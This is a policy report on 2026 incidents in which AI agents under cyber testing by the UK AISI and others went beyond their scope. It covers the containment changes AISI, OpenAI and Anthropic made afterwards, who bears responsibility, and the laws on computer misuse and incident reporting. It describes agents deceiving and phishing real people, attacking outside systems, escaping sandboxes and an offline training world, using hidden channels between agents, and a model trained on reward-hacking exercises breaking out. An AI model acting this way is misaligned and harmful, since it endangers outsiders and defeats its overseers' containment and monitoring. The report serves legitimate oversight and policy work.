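The original judgement was defensible, since a model that struggles with beginner exercises can't do much damage online. As models improved, open internet access became more dangerous as well as more informative. AISI had evidence of both from Mythos Preview's success on The Last Ones and the agent's attempt to get into AISI's own testing infrastructure. It published its finding about that attempt on 21 July and began the new evaluation four days later with the internet still open.

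### What AISI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident and promised to make three changes before resuming them. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three. Several of its teams worked on the changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre.

- **Internet access.** AISI had planned to build detailed network controls into its ranges. Staff would have to justify giving agents internet access, which had previously been the default.
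- **Monitoring.** The new monitoring watches an evaluation as it runs. AISI designed it to flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen.
- **Test design.** Testers now have to assume that a capable model may exceed its remit, and limit in advance how far it could go. AISI also planned extra checks that each task has correct instructions and that an agent can solve it by the intended route.

The checks on tasks address the faulty prompts of July. They should make results easier to interpret as well as protecting outsiders.

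AISI said it could resume "most evaluation activity", so some was still on hold, and it described the work as a first phase. Checking also remains difficult. Two months later, AISI reported a configuration error in Zero Energy. That error only distorted a result, but a similar mistake at the boundary with the internet could put outsiders at risk.

Australian government guidance gives similar advice. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) covers tests in which agents have tools or network access, or in which testers have switched off a model's safeguards. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and recommends access credentials that expire quickly and rehearsals of an emergency shutdown. AISI's simulation supports the warning about prompts, since GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked even when its instructions included an explicit sentence about scope. Such a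 sentence is easy to add and worth including, but testers also need a barrier that protects outsiders when the agent ignores it.

### OpenAI's offline world

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research systems wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each remaining kind of work separately. The company said meeting its new security standards had been very costly and had delayed research.

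OpenAI then removed live internet access from the training of all its frontier models and gave them what it calls an "offline world", a large stored copy of web content. On 20 September, a model got out of this environment through a misconfiguration. OpenAI paused frontier training, strengthened its defences and restarted on 1 October. It explained the new approach on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which also covers how it tests models internally. Models in development may not have finished their safety training, so OpenAI has more reason to isolate them than the versions it sells.

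During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents search its defences for weaknesses. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026) reproduces the company's statement that the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. Routes that were harder to exploit, or that the monitors would have detected, may still have existed. The agents also found previously unknown software flaws, ways out of the virtual machines meant to contain them, and hidden channels for communicating with one another. OpenAI says it used these discoveries to improve its defences.

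OpenAI says live internet access isn't necessary for training or for "most evaluation", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The company will keep access restricted until better safeguards justify widening it, but hasn't said how good those safeguards would have to be.

Some people doubted that such isolation was practical. In UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that separating data centres from the internet would mean moving research teams into them, and that he wasn't sure the security benefits would justify the cost to a company acting alone. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer pointed out in the same article that thousands of researchers constantly build and change the training environments. OpenAI chose to limit what the models can reach,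 and Adler seems to have had a stricter separation in mind. The engineer's point still applies to OpenAI's approach, because every change to an environment is another chance to misconfigure it.

### Anthropic's rules for itself and outside testers

Anthropic's August changes focused on hacking tests. Dey's *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* reports that outside organisations testing Anthropic models that have reduced cyber safeguards must now keep them in isolated systems with no internet access by default, check those systems beforehand and monitor the models throughout. They must also check whether any of their tasks are impossible. Before the real test, they have the model look for flaws in the set-up while supervising it closely, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Anthropic also moved its own high-risk cyber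 tests to stronger sandboxes and began blocking outgoing traffic by default on its computing clusters.

Anthropic went further in October. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* reports that it had begun restricting internet access for its newest models, and press accounts put the start about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. The accounts don't specify whether the restriction covers training, internal evaluations or both, so it is hard to tell whose policy is stricter. OpenAI's rule is clearest for training, where it allows no live internet access. Anthropic's published rule for outside testers is a default, which leaves room for exceptions.

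These rules could affect government comparisons. AISI tests Anthropic's models with the cyber classifiers off, so it fits the description of an outside tester. Suppose Anthropic allowed AISI to test its models only offline, while OpenAI allowed access to a short list of sites. An OpenAI model might then score higher just because it could download a missing tool. To compare the two fairly, AISI would have to apply the stricter rule to both, even if that meant learning less about the OpenAI model.

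### Are offline tests enough?

OpenAI's phrase "most evaluation" allows for exceptions, and those may be the tests a government needs. A developer can use stored pages to teach a model to browse, but a government wants to know what an attacker could achieve with the model and the whole internet.

Simulations can provide much of the realism needed to test attacks on computer networks. The Zero Energy simulation was hard enough to separate the Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol. The NCSC's Peter Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But it had no real users or security team, so testers couldn't use it to learn how an agent would treat a person who got in its way, or how well it could deceive one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic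 risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that testers can predict how a model will do on more tasks of the same kind. But a high score on a network without people is poor evidence about an attack that depends on them.

A closed test is also most likely to reveal the kinds of misbehaviour its designers expected, because they decide what the agent can find. AISI discovered Mythos 5's attempts to deceive real people because the agent had access to the open internet, and it built its simulation of supply-chain attacks only afterwards. A simulation is less restrictive when a language model makes up the responses, as in AISI's, because the agent can try something nobody planned for. Such a simulation might have revealed the same behaviour earlier without involving strangers.

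Even so, AISI's discovery is a weak argument for returning to open access. AISI had not set out to study how agents treat outsiders, and the people the agents approached bore a risk that AISI had underestimated. Testers could instead hire people to play the maintainers and employees on an isolated network. These participants would give less predictable answers than a language model and would know what they had agreed to. This would be slow and expensive, and people expecting an attack might be more suspicious than usual, but it would make isolated tests somewhat more realistic without putting strangers at risk.

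### How artificial surroundings change behaviour

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as a check of whether a model did the right thing given a specific input. In an artificial environment, that input may include signs that nobody can get hurt. These signs can make a model behave worse than usual, or better if it identifies the situation as a possible test of its conduct.

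Small details can reveal to an agent that its environment is simulated. When Google's engineers told their agent to visit a web address that clearly belonged to a test site, it easily recognised the test. They then let the agent use the ordinary addresses of well-known websites and redirected its requests to simulated copies. This makes the simulation more convincing, but a hacking agent may still notice it, because it examines its surroundings far more closely than an agent doing an everyday task such as finding a podcast.

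An isolated agent can also learn a lot about its testers. In April 2026, AISI reported an experiment in which it put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that identifies its environment as a government testing platform has good reason to infer that its targets aren't real.

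Giving an agent access to the real internet doesn't ensure that it will believe the people it encounters are real. In July, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated, so AISI had accepted the risks of live access without learning for certain how the agent would treat people it believed were real. Testers may learn more from a closed environment with fewer obvious signs that it is fake.

Training in an offline world might make the problem worse. A model trained with copies of websites, where its actions affect no one, could come to treat the real internet as another copy. No published result shows that this happens, and OpenAI could reduce the risk by penalising harmful actions in the copy as if they were real. But the possibility is a reason to test how models trained this way treat targets that appear real.

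## Who is responsible when a test reaches outsiders, and who must be told?

AISI and Anthropic share responsibility for the July 2026 incident, because AISI set the task and left internet access open, and Anthropic trained the model that went furthest out of scope. The people the agents approached had not agreed to any of it, but computer-misuse law fits the case poorly because it requires a person who knew the access was unauthorised. Most duties to report AI incidents apply only after serious harm. AISI made the incident public a week after detecting it.

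### The developer and the institute

The first argument for holding the developer responsible concerns how it trained the model. Anthropic attributed the summer's incidents partly to biased reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to finish a narrow task. Anthropic says it had described both problems in earlier system cards, so it probably had some warning before AISI's test.

Anthropic also has evidence that faulty training exercises can produce this kind of behaviour. In spring 2026, it stopped all changes to its training exercises for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the exercises for problems, including some that rewarded cheating. Its researchers later trained a model on 80 real exercises in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. Anthropic's public models did not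 misbehave to the same degree, but the company suspects that gaps in its checks contributed to the real incidents.

Anthropic can reply that it sells its general-release models with filters and did not design AISI's test. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the company said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. That may be true of its current systems, but in August Anthropic acknowledged that it had watched only some high-risk evaluations in real time and had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

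AISI's responsibility is easier to establish, because it controlled the conditions of the test. It wrote the instructions, some of which were faulty, and had no system for stopping a harmful action as it happened. In October, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm regardless of whether the models "behave as expected". By that standard, a model's unexpected behaviour doesn't excuse a test that reaches outsiders.

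In AISI's defence, open internet access was common practice, and the public benefits when a tester finds dangerous behaviour before criminals do. That benefit is a good reason to run such tests, but a weaker reason to make outsiders bear the risk.

Holding either Anthropic or AISI responsible does not clear the other. The open-source maintainer would have been left alone if Mythos 5 had behaved better or had been unable to reach that person. AISI could not retrain the model to behave better, and Anthropic did not run the AISI network that let the model reach the maintainer.

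### Contractors and outsiders

The break-ins during Irregular's tests are an example of how a contractor can be responsible. Irregular built the tests, and OpenAI and Anthropic both said a misconfiguration had connected their models to the internet. AISI did not blame a contractor for the July incident.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) cites a source familiar with the matter who gave a different account. The source said that the test environment had internet access to make the evaluations realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had different expectations. If that is right, the developers share more of the blame than the word "misconfiguration" suggests.

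A developer that hires a contractor can also check the contractor's work. Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to the break-ins, but that its security programme had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The company had relied largely on the test environment being set up correctly, with no second barrier if it wasn't.

Weak security may explain why an attack on outsiders succeeded, but it doesn't give a tester permission to try. Outsiders are arguably still partly responsible for their own security. Maintainers of public software have to watch for malicious code from human attackers anyway, and some of the organisations that agents broke into in 2026 had weaknesses that a criminal could have used. In AISI's case, the outsiders' caution was the main thing that prevented harm, so they unknowingly did part of the tester's job.

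### Whom AISI told, and when

AISI detected the incident on 28 July. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the institute briefed the National Cyber Security Centre and other authorities the same day. AISI published a summary and a 35-page technical report on 4 August.

Before publishing, AISI notified GitHub, which confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service. AISI and GitHub worked together to remove what the agents had left on the site and to notify the users Mythos 5 had interacted with. AISI also contacted the other people and organisations affected.

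AISI's summary doesn't give the dates of these notices, so it is hard to judge whether the people at risk were told soon enough. Even a week is a long delay for someone who has just received a malicious file from a stranger. The recipient needs a short warning before investigators understand what happened, although a public report can wait until then.

AISI was still much quicker to warn those affected than the developers had been in some of their cases. OpenAI emailed the Australian government 83 days after its agent broke into the Medicare portal. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a January break-in that the company discovered only in August. The company has since notified everyone affected. Much of the difference comes from how soon the testers noticed the attacks. AISI's alarm went off within about three days of the first out-of-scope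 action.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI said

Anthropic first responded on the social network X. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that the company thanked AISI and pointed out that the instructions had set no specific limits on internet use. Anthropic also described the test conditions as deliberately permissive and unlike those of any model it sells. It told Axios that the incident showed "the need for a broader conversation" about testing AI agents safely.

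OpenAI published its own account on the same day as AISI. It also emphasised that the models had reduced safeguards, and said that neither AISI's incident nor the one at Irregular involved ChatGPT or any other public product.

Both companies were right about the conditions, which matter to customers who want to know whether the product on sale will do the same. But the conditions are less reassuring about other uses, because developers run models with weaker safeguards inside their own companies. AISI warned that harm may come from agents used in internal research as well as from people who misuse public products.

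Anthropic's position changed as it investigated, and by the end of August it was treating the incidents as failures of both security and alignment. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which Anthropic published on 23 October alongside AISI's investigation, states that Mythos 5's actions "impacted real people and organizations".

### Computer-misuse law when nobody intended a break-in

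The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer with the intention of gaining access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. An AI agent isn't a person in law, so prosecutors would have to show that someone at AISI or Anthropic had that intention and knowledge. AISI's staff meant the agents to break into a simulated network that AISI had set up for the purpose. On the wording of the Act, the staff don't seem to have committed this offence, although a person who deliberately did what Mythos 5 did might have.

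Another offence in the Act covers people who are reckless about damaging a computer, but they too must know that their actions are unauthorised.

A tester that repeated the exercise unchanged would have a weaker defence. Agents went out of scope in 10 of AISI's 122 runs. If each run carried the same independent risk, the chance of another 122 runs without an incident would be about 1 in 34,000. English courts can find that someone intended a result if they foresaw it as virtually certain, but this rule was developed mainly in murder cases, so it is uncertain how far it would help a prosecutor here.

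The main American law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, similarly applies mainly to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Some provisions punish an intruder for damage caused recklessly or even by accident, but the intrusion itself must be intentional. Victims can sue under the Act, but they have to prove the same violation.

An outsider harmed by a test would probably have a better chance with a claim for negligence, which requires only a failure to take reasonable care. AISI's admission that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access would help such a claim. But the outsider would also have to prove a loss, and English courts rarely award damages for purely financial losses caused by carelessness. A maintainer whose only loss was an afternoon spent dealing with fake accounts would have little to claim.

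British law treats a government tester somewhat differently from a private one. Statutes generally don't bind the Crown, which includes government departments, unless Parliament makes clear that they do. Individual officials don't share that protection, and people can sue the government for its employees' negligence.

The American Act exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective and intelligence activities by law-enforcement and intelligence agencies. The National Security Agency might claim this exemption for tests under the June executive order, though calling an accidental attack on an outsider "authorised" would be odd. CAISI would find the exemption harder to claim because it is part of a standards agency.

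Courts have not yet settled how these laws apply to an agent that acts on its own, and AISI's case may not help them do so. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that the Cabinet Office, which now oversees AISI, did not immediately say whether anyone had contacted the police about possible Computer Misuse Act offences or whether anyone affected was considering legal action.

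### Duties to report an incident

In September 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked the AI minister what reporting requirements covered incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, and whether they were adequate. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she also asked whether developers' voluntary commitments were still enough. Britain has no general AI law that would set reporting requirements for such incidents.

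Existing laws elsewhere cover some incidents in tests, but would probably have missed AISI's:

| Law | Who must report | Why it probably did not cover AISI's incident |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | It requires a serious incident, which the Act defines by outcomes such as death or major damage |
| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models | Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury |
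| UK data-protection law | The organisation responsible for the personal data | It requires a breach of personal data that may put people at risk |

The first two laws also treat testing differently from ordinary use. The EU Act mostly exempts tests of a model before it goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A test on a simulated network with an open internet connection could arguably count as either. California's law also covers models that deceive their own developer to get around the developer's controls, but it excludes tests designed to bring out such deception. Mythos 5 deceived people other than its developer, so this part of the law doesn't fit either.

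Data-protection law applies whether or not the intruder was part of a test. The organisation that was attacked would usually be the one that has to tell the regulator, within 72 hours, about a breach that may put people at risk. It might therefore have to report an intrusion that only a developer or tester could explain.

None of these laws clearly requires a government institute to report a near miss in its own test. There is a good case for such a duty, because near misses reveal faults before anyone gets hurt. For similar reasons, METR (2026) published an account of two attacks by outsiders on its systems, although it believed the attackers had got no sensitive information.

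It is hard to decide which events must be reported. In AISI's cheating study, the five models attempted to cheat in about 260 of 2,375 runs, so a duty to report every broken rule would have produced hundreds of reports from that study alone. A duty that applied only when an agent acted against an outside person or system would be easier to follow, and it would have covered the ten AISI runs in July where this happened.

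### Naming the models

AISI named Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in its incident report, so customers can ask the developers about those models and researchers can look for the same behaviour in later versions. AISI's earlier tests of safeguards on 22 models were less useful for these purposes because the models were anonymised. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* argues that companies in regulated industries can no longer leave AI security to vendors they trust. To act on that advice, companies need to know how particular products performed.

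Naming a model can also be unfair. The faulty instructions may have affected some models more than others, and Järviniemi and colleagues later found similar problems in models that AISI had not named. By then, the first headlines had linked the behaviour to two companies. The title of the entry in *Supply chains*, part of the AI Incident Database's public catalogue, describes the incident as unsanctioned actions by "Anthropic and OpenAI AI Agents" during AISI's evaluations. It doesn't mention that AISI had left the internet open.

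The unfairness is a reason to publish the test conditions with the name. AISI did this, stating how many runs each model had, that the filters were off and that some instructions were faulty. If AISI had withheld the names, readers might have suspected every developer, including those of the five models that took no out-of-scope actions.

Testers also worry that openness will help attackers. Naming a closed model gives an attacker little help, because the public version has filters. But an attacker who reads that an open-weight model hacks unusually well knows which one to download. Describing an agent's methods in detail is riskier than naming either kind of model. Testers can leave out those details, and should also avoid identifying a victim that has not yet fixed its weakness. AISI did not identify the open-source project.

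The American centre has been less open. It has named models in joint reports with AISI, but it stopped publishing its own reports on the safety of particular systems. Officials may have good reasons to keep some tests secret, but doing so prevents other testers from learning from any mistakes made in them.

The need for voluntary access could also bias what testers publish, because only developers of closed models can punish a tester by withholding their next model. If testers name companies only when doing so doesn't risk their future access, the public record will overstate the share of failures that come from open-weight models.

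### Who checks the tester?

AISI discovered the July incident, investigated it and wrote the first report on it. It was open about its mistakes, but an organisation investigating itself can choose which of its decisions to examine. In August, AISI announced that it planned to have METR carry out an independent review, and that the two organisations were still working out the scope. By late October, AISI was sharing transcripts with METR. METR has not published any findings about AISI.

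For a complete review, METR would need internal emails, risk assessments and interviews as well as transcripts. The transcripts show what the agents did, but not who at AISI approved open internet access, whether anyone objected, or why the evaluation went ahead four days after the institute published an account of an agent attacking its own infrastructure. AISI's October investigation dealt mainly with the model's behaviour, so METR's review could add most by examining the institute's decisions.

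METR is a sensible choice of reviewer because it understands these tests and has already investigated the Hugging Face attack. But it runs similar evaluations itself, so it has a stake in the reputation of AI testing. In August, METR said that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders, and promised a fuller update. Anthropic also planned to have METR review its incidents. If one small nonprofit reviews OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, it could miss the same kinds of problems in all three reviews.

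An outside review can be useful before it even begins. Anthropic found its fourth incident while it was gathering transcripts to share with METR.

Parliament can ask questions about money and policy that METR can't, but it has had trouble getting a meeting with AISI. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to the institute's director that AISI had not confirmed a July meeting request until September, and had then offered a date when MPs would be away. AISI was dealing with a serious incident for part of that time, but the committee oversees public bodies on behalf of voters and has a strong claim to an answer.

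In a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu calls for outside assessors in the United States, modelled on a federal scheme for approving cloud services. These assessors would help catch badly designed tests, but would do less for outsiders harmed by such tests unless they also reviewed incidents.

### Proposals for common rules

Anthropic has written the most extensive rules for outside testers. It requires isolation and monitoring, and asks testers to state in every prompt which targets, actions and networks are in scope. They must phrase the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that there is no internet access may be false. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the tester to decide whether they can reliably stop a model that goes out of scope.

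These are good rules, and most address something that went wrong in 2026. But the company that wrote them is setting conditions for its own examiners, and it could use them to block an embarrassing test, even if it has no such intention now. If OpenAI and Google wrote their own versions, AISI would also have to satisfy several sets of rules. Axios reports that OpenAI is working with Irregular on a paper about best practice in containing models during tests, so competing versions are a real possibility.

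A government institute is better placed to write one set of rules for everyone. On 12 October, AISI published its view of the technical practices that AI developers most urgently need, and said it would develop them with industry and others. The international network of testing institutes had met in Seoul in July to work on best practice in evaluation. Shared rules would make results easier to compare, which OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for. But AISI would then help set the standard for judging its own conduct, and developers could still ignore rules with no legal force.

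Legislation could make the rules binding. One way would be to create the separate AI regulator that MPs called for in November, which could enforce rules on both testers and developers. But rules set in law would be slower to change. AISI's old policy on internet access became dangerous within a few model generations, and a detailed law could become outdated just as quickly. Parliament could reduce this risk by legislating only for duties that don't depend on technology, such as promptly warning affected outsiders and keeping the records they need to trace an attack. The regulator could then set the technical rules.

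Better rules also depend on accurate accounts of what has gone wrong. METR's president told a US Senate subcommittee in September that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about how AI systems had behaved (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Companies or officials who expect punishment for every incident they report have a reason to look less hard for the next one. A law could encourage reporting by reducing penalties for testers who warn outsiders quickly, while keeping heavier ones for those who conceal an attack.
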